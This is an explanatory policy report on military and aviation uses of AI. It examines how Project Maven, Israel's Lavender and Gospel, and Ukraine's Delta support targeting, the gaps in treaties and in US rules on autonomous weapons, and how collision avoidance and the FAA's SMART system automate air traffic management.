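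Even a treaty might not cover software that recommends targets. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, and an officer's click counts as intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has used broader wording. Three days after the conference, its president told the UN Security Council that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). The words "technology or method" could include decision support.

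Other forums already discuss military AI in general, but they have not produced binding rules. A UN resolution of December 2025 encourages such talks. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain began in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China endorsed a modest call to action. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, testing and clear chains of command. The United States and China declined to sign, although the declaration had no legal force.

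### Nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is political and gives neither country a way to check the other's command systems.

The Lima wording is also narrower than a pledge that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, which promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. Under the Lima wording, a state could automate a post like Stanislav Petrov's, which informs a decision to launch without making it, as long as a leader gave the final order.

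The Senate committee's draft would similarly prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons.

### Air traffic and network defence

Civil aviation puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a system. For large passenger aircraft, American rules require each catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet flying 15 million hours a year would suffer a given failure about once in 67 years. No manufacturer can demonstrate this by test flights alone, since one aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Engineers instead combine tests with backup systems, analysis of how parts fail, and software that they can trace, function by function,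 to written requirements.

Ground systems for air traffic control fall under separate rules, which also require an assessment before any change. European providers must complete a safety assessment, and the FAA must assess the risks of changes to its own systems. One weakness of the American arrangement is that the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates it, although a separate office inside the agency oversees the part that runs it.

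This method works poorly for machine learning because nobody can trace each of a neural network's millions of learned numbers to a requirement. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety therefore separates models that stop learning before use from those that keep learning during use, and proposes starting with low-risk uses.

Directive 3000.09 also requires testing before use, but its standard is "sufficient confidence," with no numerical threshold. The officials who judge whether that standard is met work for the department that wants the weapon. Some of the difference from aircraft certification is justified because an aircraft certifier doesn't have to predict how an enemy will try to make the system fail.

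Network defence has no comparable requirement. The directive exempts autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and US Cyber Command sets its own limits on AI agents. The European Union's AI Act excludes purely military systems. In civil infrastructure, the act treats AI safety components as high-risk, but its preamble exempts components used solely for cybersecurity. In most cases a network's owner decides what its software may disconnect. This is reasonable for an office laptop, which staff can reconnect in minutes, but less so for a hospital or a power company, where disconnecting the wrong machine could hurt people who had no say in the rules.

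| Use | Main limits | Needed before use |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (US) | Directive 3000.09; law of armed conflict | Testing, and senior approval twice unless exempt or waived |
| Target recommendation and planning (US) | General AI principles; law of armed conflict | No senior review under the directive |
| Unarmed reconnaissance (US) | General AI principles | No senior review under the directive |
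| Decision to use nuclear weapons (US and China) | Political statement | Human control, with no outside check |
| Civil air traffic control (US and EU) | Aviation safety rules | Safety assessment |
| Network defence | Mostly the owner's own policy | Mostly the owner's decision |

### Binding limits

Supporters of binding limits argue that a government can drop a policy as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to put limits into the defence bill. Its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 at any time without a vote. Trump's order of 5 June supports this objection, whatever the new text contains. Contracts are no more durable, as the Pentagon showed when it rejected Anthropic's restrictions. Many governments at Geneva add that the existing laws of war were not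 written with automated targeting in mind.

Opponents answer that existing law already binds everyone who uses force, with or without a machine. They also doubt that lawyers can define what to ban. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, though it calls for the Pentagon to update its definitions, not abandon them. Another objection is that cheating would be hard to detect. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the difference between a supervised and an unsupervised drone may be one software setting, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave.

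The objections about definition and cheating are strong against a general ban but weaker against narrow duties. Congress can define a requirement to keep targeting records, and American auditors can check compliance without access to Chinese or Russian software. Such a law would also slow operators very little, because software can write the record while they work. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would put a country at a greater disadvantage if an opponent ignored it, so governments have better reason to insist on reciprocity for that ban.

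States that want a treaty can also negotiate one outside the consensus rule. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after the same convention had produced only partial restrictions. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw, citing the threat from Russia.

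## Reconnaissance and targeting systems in use

Maven is the best documented of the programs that recommend targets but carry no weapon. Most of what outsiders know about how it works comes from Pentagon and Palantir demonstrations, company documents that CSIS reviewed, and interviews by one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg. The demonstrations show how the makers want people to use the program, but a tired staff in a war may skip or merge some of the steps.

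### From sensor to strike

Project Maven was first meant to make up for a shortage of analysts. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Maven, says analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data from separate systems and 3 percent analysing it.

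The table divides the path from sensor data to a strike into eight stages.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data feeds | Brings imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents into one system | Direct many of the sensors |
| 2. Image recognition | Draws a labelled box around each possible target | Nothing yet |
| 3. Validation | Presents the label for review | Analysts accept or reject it |
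| 4. Fusion | Shows all the sources on one map, with friendly forces | Compare the sources, rule out unlawful targets, set priorities |
| 5. Ranking | Proposes aircraft or units that could strike, in order | An operator compares them and picks one |
| 6. Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| 7. Strike | Sends the order | Crews fire |
| 8. Assessment | Shows new imagery and stores the findings | Analysts judge the damage |

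The software therefore senses, interprets and proposes options, and people choose among them. A human is in the loop at stage 6. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to Maven by 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since then.

The recognition software at stage 2 scores every candidate and draws boxes only around those above a threshold that someone has set. Lowering the threshold helps the software find more of the real tanks, but it also marks more tractors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says satellite images now reach commanders within minutes with the boxes already on them, whereas commanders used to wait hours for the images alone (Defense One).

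People check a target at two points. At stage 3, an analyst decides whether the box really contains a rocket launcher, and at stage 6, a commander decides whether to attack it. Officials who say that a human decides usually mean the check at stage 6. An initially sceptical Army artillery officer told Manson how he came to handle the stream of possible targets: "Accept. Accept. Accept." He could see little of why the machine had flagged them, according to GZERO Media (2026). A commander who later receives such a target may assume that somebody has examined it.

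The ranking at stage 5 compares possible attackers by time to strike, distance and fuel, so it can be no more accurate than the data on those forces. In Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows*, Major Brandon Rose of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps says that supply reports can be 18 to 24 hours old, and inaccurate, by the time they reach a corps headquarters. A program that relied on them might recommend a battery that had already fired its rockets. In Blanco's *The Brain of the Battlefield* (2026), a staff analyst at the Army's V Corps says that AI tools risk producing inconsistent or unusable results unless a unit adapts them to the way it works.

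### What language models added

Language models came to Maven years after image recognition. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that they speed up the steps that lead to a decision and do not find targets in pictures.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, described two uses for AI models. A model can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, and might find, for instance, that the same trucks visit a depot every third night. It can also help an analyst work out what an enemy intends and develop courses of action in response. Palantir's documents describe more ordinary tools, which let users question a model about documents they upload, build assistants that draw on their own unit's data, and create small programs without writing code. Another tool helps staff with the slow process of deciding what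 they may show to allies.

The models also influence which targets are considered for attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a commander can ask for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Newspaper accounts of Claude "generating targets" are compatible with Manson's account if they mean this kind of listing, in which the model selects from intelligence that Maven already holds.

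Mistakes in text are harder to catch than mistakes in pictures. An analyst who doubts a box drawn on an image can look at the image itself, but checking a sentence in a summary requires opening the original reports, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save. In Harding's *AI at war in Iran*, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, warns that other AI tools could repeat and amplify an invented detail from one AI-written briefing.

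The usual measure of what the models contributed comes from a single anonymous official at the NGA. Manson (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that, according to this official, the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, image recognition raised this to 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. CSIS and GZERO Media both repeat Manson's figures, so they do not independently confirm them.

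It is also unclear whether the official was counting targets the military could "hit", as Manson's book says, or targets the system could "process", as GZERO Media says. The second reading is more plausible, because a language model doesn't supply more aircraft or bombs. The busiest day on public record in the war with Iran had a little over 1,000 targets, about a fifth of the supposed capacity. Nobody has published a test comparing the same staff's work with and without the language models.

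### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The most quoted evidence for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps has run about every three months since 2020. Soldiers and software developers practise the whole sequence from finding a target to firing at it, first in simulation and eventually with live ammunition.

In the first exercise, an algorithm picked out an inflatable tank in commercial satellite imagery of the corps' base in North Carolina, and the system passed the target to a Marine missile unit. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes. The corps' deputy commander said that by August 2024 it took less than one. These times cover only sending a target from one unit to another, not deciding that the object was a tank or that they should attack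 it. The NGA's director made a broader claim in Breaking Defense (2025), saying that one targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes during an exercise.

The best-known result comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. The 2003 cell handled targets that had to be struck quickly and drew on more than 2,000 staff. Many regard it as the most efficient in American military history.

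Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and in June 2023 they watched one development exercise. They did not run a controlled comparison. Probasco was studying how the Army and the companies had built Maven, and she deliberately left out details of an operational system. She does not say who measured the two cells, or whether "performance" means targets per day, speed or accuracy.

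Later versions of the claim are stronger than the original. Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers had managed the "same workload". By 2026 CSET was writing, citing Probasco's earlier paper, that 20 people had accomplished what "had required a team of 2,000" in 2003. But a cell can benefit from 2,000 people without needing them all, and some of them probably also did other work.

Several differences between the two cells make the ratio of 100 to one hard to interpret:

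- The 2003 cell worked in a war, against an enemy who moved and hid. The corps fired at practice targets.
- Communications, satellites and ordinary software improved over 20 years, so AI accounts for only part of any gain.
- The 20 people do not include the developers who supported them. At least 21 companies took part in building the system.
- There are no published figures for wrong identifications or expected civilian harm in either cell.

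The result is still useful evidence that a small staff can run the whole process. Isolating the effect of AI would require a different experiment, in which two similar teams faced the same targets and only one used the recognition software and language models.

Army leaders' more ambitious goal is for a unit to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people only reviewed targets, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Reporters sometimes present this goal as something Maven already achieves. The most recent exercise on record, in spring 2026, dealt with more basic problems, such as moving data to and from a new Army ground station. Its details are classified.

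### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States began using Maven in a war far larger than any exercise. Officials have published totals for three periods. The last column is based on an assumed 30-minute check.

| Period | Targets struck | Average interval | Reviewers busy at all times, at 30 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 86 seconds | 21 |
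| First 11 days | 5,500 | 2 min 53 s | 10 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 4 min 13 s | 7 |

A tempo of one target every 86 seconds does not by itself prove that review was superficial, because several people can check different targets at once. To keep 21 reviewers at work around the clock in eight-hour shifts, a command needs 63 people, a manageable number for the headquarters of a major war. It would need more if staff rejected many candidates, since each rejection also takes time, or if every target needed an analyst, a lawyer and a weapons specialist.

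Nobody outside the military can say how many targets were checked on the first day, because planners had prepared for the war and may have checked many beforehand. Manson distinguishes targets that staff had chosen in advance from "dynamic" ones, which were moving or had not been on any list, but the Pentagon has not published the proportions. If planners had already examined 800 of the first 1,000 targets, about four reviewers could have spent half an hour on each of the remaining 200. The White House's accounting of 8 April, which Klare summarises, includes 1,450 targets connected with industry, and planners could have chosen fixed sites such as factories in advance. The slower pace after the first day also suggests a prepared list, though a shortage of munitions or of remaining targets would have had the same effect.

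Targets approved in advance still need to be checked on the day of the strike, because a building's use can change after an analyst has approved it. Outdated information is the leading explanation for the American strike on a school in Minab.

When Admiral Cooper said that humans make every final decision, he also said that AI can turn processes of hours or days into seconds. The two claims are consistent, because he was describing how fast software sifts data, and a person could still deliberate afterwards. But neither he nor the Pentagon has said how long approvals took in Iran, how many targets one officer handled in a shift, or how often anyone refused. Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the British think tank RUSI, told Harding that he expected the Americans to spend longer than the 20 seconds per target reported from Gaza. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing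 analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no measurements of either.

The strike totals have also changed meaning as people repeated them. In April the White House counted everything the US military had struck. In September, Harper reports, Stanley said that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days and called the result "magic on the battlefield". Maven may have helped with every one of those strikes, if only by displaying the target on a map. The number of targets that Maven found first, or that people would have missed without it, is not public.

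Measuring Maven's contribution would require a similar campaign against a similar enemy by a command that lacked it. The nearest substitute is an older war, and that comparison casts some doubt on CSIS's claim that the scale of the first day was ten times what had been possible before Maven. US Air Force statistics for the 2003 invasion of Iraq count almost 20,000 aim points struck in about a month, or more than 600 a day. One target can contain several aim points, so the number of targets was lower, but a large air force with a prepared list could keep up a very high tempo long before Maven existed. Maven probably changed how many people this takes and how quickly they can add targets that were not on the list.

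Nearly every witness, including Stanley, Cooper and Palantir, also has an interest in Maven's reputation. Manson interviewed hundreds of people, including critics, but Kraus (2026) points out in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that leaders of military projects may have given Manson a curated view. The project has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, so other journalists cannot easily check her account.

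### How often the recognition is right

A quick check of a system's output is much safer when the system is rarely wrong. Few figures on Maven's accuracy are public, and the newest is almost three years old.

| Date | Figure | First public source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 60 percent correct after a few days of trials, about 80 percent after a week or so | Defense One |
| Early deployment in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Manson's book |
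| February 2024 | Tanks identified correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for soldiers; 30 percent in snow | Bloomberg |

The 80 percent figure comes from Defense One (2017), which described software picking out people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated the figure and credited Defense One, so the two articles count as one source. Secondary accounts such as *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* and Nordot repeat the 2024 figures from Bloomberg. Nordot says the comparison involved several types of imagery, but does not give the number of pictures or how the testers chose them. The 24-point difference is therefore a rough indication, and it applies to tanks, which are among the easier military objects to recognise.

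The first two rows can both be true of the same software, although they seem to contradict each other. In an invented example, a region contains 100 tanks and 5,000 other vehicles. The software finds 80 of the tanks and mistakes 2 percent of the other vehicles for tanks, which makes 100 false alarms. It has found 80 percent of the tanks, yet 100 of the 180 boxes on the screen are wrong. The share of false boxes grows as the target becomes rarer. A commander needs to know both how many real targets the software misses and how many of its boxes are false, and can't learn either from a single "accuracy" figure.

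A performance figure from one place may not hold in another. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American staff found that Maven's algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. They collected more satellite images and had companies retrain the software overnight, partly on pictures of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises also noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. In both cases, people spotted the problem because they could still judge the images themselves.

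Newer official statements contain no comparable numbers. The NGA says Maven is highly accurate at telling objects from non-objects. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency has also accredited two models against its criteria for accuracy and reliability, but it has not published their scores. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that image recognition helped analysts get through 40 percent more imagery in a year, which is a measure of volume, not accuracy. Image recognition has improved a great deal since early 2024, so 60 percent should not be cited as Maven's accuracy today. Still, it would be wrong to assume that the problem has gone away, because the agency has current figures and could publish at least some of them but has not.

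Correctly labelling an object does not settle whether it is a lawful target. Manson credits Maven with spotting a person hiding in bushes during an American raid, whom every human screener had missed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, it detected a vehicle that people had also overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the dispute is about who was in it, which image recognition scores do not measure.

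Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. He states in his headline that harm increased. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so he could not compare strikes with and without it. Changes in the fighting or in the rules for strikes could also explain an increase.

### Delta, Gospel and Lavender

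Ukraine's Delta resembles Maven's map more than its targeting process. It grew out of work by volunteers and soldiers. It combines reports from drones, sensors and people into a shared picture that troops can open in a web browser. Ukraine has added software that recognises equipment in drone video, but many entries still come from people marking what they have seen. Its main benefit is that units can see what neighbouring units have seen, which would be valuable even without AI.

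Staff of the 18th Airborne Corps also used Maven to help defend Ukraine. They found Russian equipment and sent the locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a term they chose to avoid the legal implications of "targets". According to Kraus, they sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The Ukrainians, who had their own sources of information, then decided whether to fire, although the time between proposal and attack could shrink to seconds.

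Israel's Lavender system marks people as suspected militants, and its Gospel system recommends structures as targets. The most widely quoted figures on Lavender come from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* in 2024. They said the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that such systems are merely tools for analysts, who must verify each target independently. Harding and the experts he quotes repeat the officers' figures, but neither side has released records that would show whose account is accurate.

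A mistake by Lavender is harder to detect than a misidentified tank. An analyst can look at a picture of a tank, but Lavender infers membership of an armed group from things like phone use and personal contacts, and checking that inference means going through the evidence. Twenty seconds per name is too short for this. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,000 names in under six hours, and if the reported error rate is right, about 100 of them would be the wrong people.

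## Air traffic and military airspace systems in use

Civil aviation delegates the most to machines when little time is left to prevent a collision. Three layers keep airliners apart, and each later layer handles conflicts that the previous one missed.

| Layer | Time before a possible collision | What the machine does | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow planning | Hours or more | Predicts where too many aircraft will gather | Traffic managers |
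| Conflict detection | Minutes | Flags pairs of aircraft on converging paths | The controller |
| Collision avoidance | Under a minute | Tells the pilots to climb or descend | The machine |

Military airspace needs the same layers, but shells, missiles and drones also pass through it, and not everything in it reports its position.

### Two airliners closing at 900 knots

British trainee controllers learn to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). Two airliners flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 450 knots, close at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute.

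Conflict detection software first predicts both paths, in the simplest case by assuming that neither aircraft turns. It then compares the predicted separation with the minimum. If the two are 60 nautical miles apart now, the distance after *t* minutes is 60 − 15*t*. It falls below 5 after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and reaches zero after four minutes. When paths cross at an angle, the moment of closest approach is

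*t = −(r · v) / |v|²*

where *r* is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and *v* is its relative velocity. The software flags the pair if they will be too close at that moment both sideways and vertically.

The last part is to propose a change. If only one of the two airliners turns, by an angle θ when they are a distance D apart, they will miss each other by D × sin(θ/2). The turn needed to keep them 5 nautical miles apart grows quickly as they get closer.

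| Distance apart | Time until separation is lost | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 nautical miles | 3 min 40 s | 10° |
| 42.5 nautical miles | 2 min 30 s | 14° |
| 20 nautical miles | 1 min | 29° |
| 10 nautical miles | 20 s | 60° |

The American alert for high-altitude traffic would first flag this pair at roughly the point shown in the second row. The figures do not include the time a turn takes. An airliner at this speed turns about one degree a second, so in the last case the two aircraft would pass each other before the turn was complete.

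Carvell and colleagues say that the tools in use predict paths and flag conflicts but don't suggest what to do, so the controller has to work out a solution. A sector with 15 aircraft contains 105 pairs, so a turn that solves one conflict can easily create another. Trainee controllers learn to give instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if the pilots received no further instructions, which protects against a blocked radio channel or a distracted controller.

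### TCAS and ACAS X

If the controller misses the conflict, airliners rely on their onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without help from the ground. About once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to the transponder on each nearby aircraft, which replies with the aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay in the reply, then divides it by the closing speed to estimate the time left until their closest approach. At cruising altitude, it warns the crew of traffic when about 48 seconds remain and issues an instruction, such as "climb", at about 35 seconds. For the two airliners in the example, these times correspond to distances of 12 and just under 9 nautical miles. The two TCAS units exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

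The designers assumed that a pilot takes five seconds to respond and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. In the remaining 30 seconds, one airliner climbs about 700 feet and the other descends about 700 feet, so they pass about 1,400 feet apart vertically.

A controller would have half a minute to notice a possible collision, think of a solution and say it over the radio. International rules therefore require pilots to follow an instruction from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if the controller has told them the opposite. This rule became more explicit after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

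TCAS performs every step up to and including choosing the manoeuvre, and the pilot flies it. Formally a human is in the loop, but the pilot is not supposed to weigh the advice. On some Airbus models the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself while the crew supervises, which puts them on the loop.

This much delegation is tolerable partly because the task is narrow, both aircraft cooperate, and nobody is trying to fool the system. A false alarm usually results in an altitude change of a few hundred feet. In missile defence, a false alarm can lead to the shooting down of a friendly aircraft, as happened with Patriot in 2003.

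TCAS also can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no instructions within about 1,000 feet of the ground, where an instruction to descend could be fatal. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided at about 300 feet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS had warned of traffic but, by design, gave no instructions at that height. A bill before the House in April 2026 has sections on collision prevention systems and on a task force to improve the conflict alert that controllers use (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

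The successor to TCAS, called ACAS X, chooses its instructions differently. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand and revised over decades. For ACAS X, designers built a statistical model of how encounters develop and gave each outcome a cost, very high for a collision and low for an unnecessary alert. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the expected cost of every instruction in every situation. The aircraft carries the results as a table. In flight, the unit estimates how likely each situation *s* is and picks the instruction *a* with the lowest value of

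*Σ P(s) × Q(s, a)*

where P is the probability and Q the cost from the table. With invented costs of 10,000 for a collision and 10 for an alert that reliably prevents one, the unit would stay silent until the risk passed one in 1,000. The designers therefore decide how cautious the machine will be, years before any encounter. The table doesn't change in flight, so testers can examine exactly what crews will get.

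### SMART and the planning window

On 17 April 2026, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that a new AI system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), would identify conflicts up to two hours before they happen, Travel Tomorrow reported. According to The Next Web's *Palantir, Thales, and a startup are competing* (2026), the existing planning window is 15 minutes, and the bidders are Palantir, the European defence company Thales, and Air Space Intelligence.

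Duffy spoke less than four weeks after an Air Canada Express flight hit a fire truck on a runway at New York's LaGuardia Airport. According to The Next Web, one controller was doing two jobs at the time, and the automatic runway warning failed because the system could not form a high-confidence track when vehicles merged near the runway. SMART would not have spotted the truck, though at best it might leave controllers less overloaded by smoothing traffic. A separate FAA tool shows controllers the aircraft and vehicles on the ground, and the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it has been installed at 100 of 220 airports.

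"Conflict" has a looser meaning in SMART than in conflict detection. A 10-knot error in the wind forecast shifts an aircraft by 2.5 nautical miles in 15 minutes and by 20 nautical miles in two hours, which is four times the minimum separation. Programs cannot reliably predict two hours ahead which two airliners will pass too close to each other, but they can predict congestion, which is enough for adjusting flight times and routes.

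Air Space Intelligence won the contract on 22 June. The FAA's written announcement gave neither price nor term, but Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) cites the agency as giving a price of $875 million over 12 years, or about $73 million a year. That sum pays for SMART and the larger data platform it is part of. According to The Air Current's *FAA awards key $875 million air traffic management contract*, an FAA official said that validation would begin in autumn and that full implementation was due by the end of 2028.

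*How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) cites one participant as saying that SMART isn't focused on "safety critical functions". Two bidders, Thales and Air Space Intelligence, said that it would not replace controllers' second-by-second decisions, while another, Palantir, declined to comment. Vendors have a reason to say this, because regulators demand much more proof for functions whose failure can kill people. But the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, also describes a "planning layer" and leaves separation to controllers, and the president of the controllers' union has given a similar account.

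*FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART went into limited use around Washington on 21 September. On 10 November the FAA extended it to all 22 centers that handle high-altitude traffic. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes several human checks. Specialists in Washington analyse the output and send recommendations to the national command center in Virginia. The command center passes them to local facilities, whose managers decide whether to use them.

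The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights in those first 50 days, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. That is fewer than four of the roughly 45,000 flights in the US each day. The agency has not explained how it estimated what the flights would have done otherwise. At four a day, people can study every recommendation. If SMART rerouted even 1 percent of US flights, the specialists in Washington would get a recommendation about every three minutes, day and night, and their capacity to review them would start to matter.

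Members of Congress doubt that the FAA tested SMART enough. On 9 October more than two dozen of them asked it to suspend the rollout and explain a planned 90-day evaluation. The FAA expanded SMART nationwide on day 50 of that evaluation period. Tests may have continued alongside the expansion, but the FAA did not address this in its announcement. In *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, Ryan (2026) reports that 24 House Democrats then asked for evidence of validation, plans for an outage, and a response to reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout.

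Their letter also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as a cause, because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. SMART has long-term funding and is used nationwide, but it is not yet infrastructure, because it works alongside the older systems and controllers could keep aircraft apart without it.

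Delegating air traffic planning to software gives people more time, whereas software that speeds up strikes gives them less. A manager who learns of congestion two hours ahead instead of 15 minutes has eight times as long to respond. If nobody acts on a recommendation, the flight keeps its original plan and may arrive late. Better planning can also help controllers. If it cut the number of aircraft in a busy sector from 15 to 12, a controller would have five seconds a minute for each instead of four. However, earlier forecasts are more often wrong, so managers will sometimes send flights around storms that never form.

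### AI controllers in simulators

According to Carvell and colleagues, no system in use as of January 2026 automated air traffic controllers' decisions. The closest was ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that relies on rules of thumb and was not yet in operation. Carvell and colleagues attribute the slow progress over half a century of research largely to academic studies that simplify the job too much to represent it accurately.

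Researchers in Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, adapted NATS's first course for human trainees to AI agents. The human course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. An AI agent can practise on those exercises before it controls traffic in three half-hour test scenarios it has never seen, while an instructor grades it on a four-point scale. The agent passes only if a certified assessor, after reading the instructors' reports, finds it satisfactory in every area.

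Carvell and colleagues tried the procedure on two prototypes, neither of which is a language model. Hawk follows a decision tree based on interviews with controllers. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft and keeps adjusting the paths to make them safer and shorter. To check whether the grades were consistent, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees.

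Even passing the course would mean less for an agent than for a person. The agents send instructions straight to the simulator, so the simulation doesn't test whether they can cope with a pilot who mishears. The course is also only the first stage towards a licence.

The simulator is a digital twin, a detailed software copy of British airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports that it simulates the whole London area at about ten times real time, and controllers can interrupt an agent, question it and replay what it did. The next milestone, planned for 2026, is an experiment in which an agent receives real-time traffic data (Aerospace America). NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) still described Bluebird as research into modelling and decision support. NATS first used the twin operationally in autumn 2025, to test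 trainee controllers (NATS, 2026).

In 2022, China's civil aviation regulator published a plan for "smart" aviation that includes air traffic management. Researchers at Sichuan University have developed speech recognition for controllers' radio traffic, which can help check whether a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. This work involves sensing and some interpreting, and does not show that Chinese software directs airliners by itself.

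Small delivery drones are an exception because no human controller keeps them apart. Since 2024 the FAA has allowed competing companies to fly them in the same airspace near Dallas, where their software exchanges flight plans and avoids overlaps before take-off. The drones fly low and carry no passengers, so the FAA could delegate more to software than it has for airliners.

### Aircraft, drones and artillery in the same air

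Over a battlefield, aircraft must also avoid their own side's shells. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees to hit a target 24 km away would climb to a quarter of its range, 6 km or almost 20,000 feet, and fly for about 70 seconds. A drone at 100 knots covers 3.6 km in that time. Real trajectories differ, but they also cross the heights where helicopters and many drones fly.

Armed forces usually keep airspace users apart by dividing up the air beforehand. Alongside the daily order that assigns aircraft to missions, staff issue an airspace control order that reserves routes, altitudes and blocks of air for particular users. An artillery battery might have a block to itself for 30 minutes. This method needs no radar and works despite jamming, but it wastes space if the guns fire for only two of those minutes. Controlling aircraft by radar and radio is more flexible, but it works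 badly when crews switch off their transponders to hide from the enemy.

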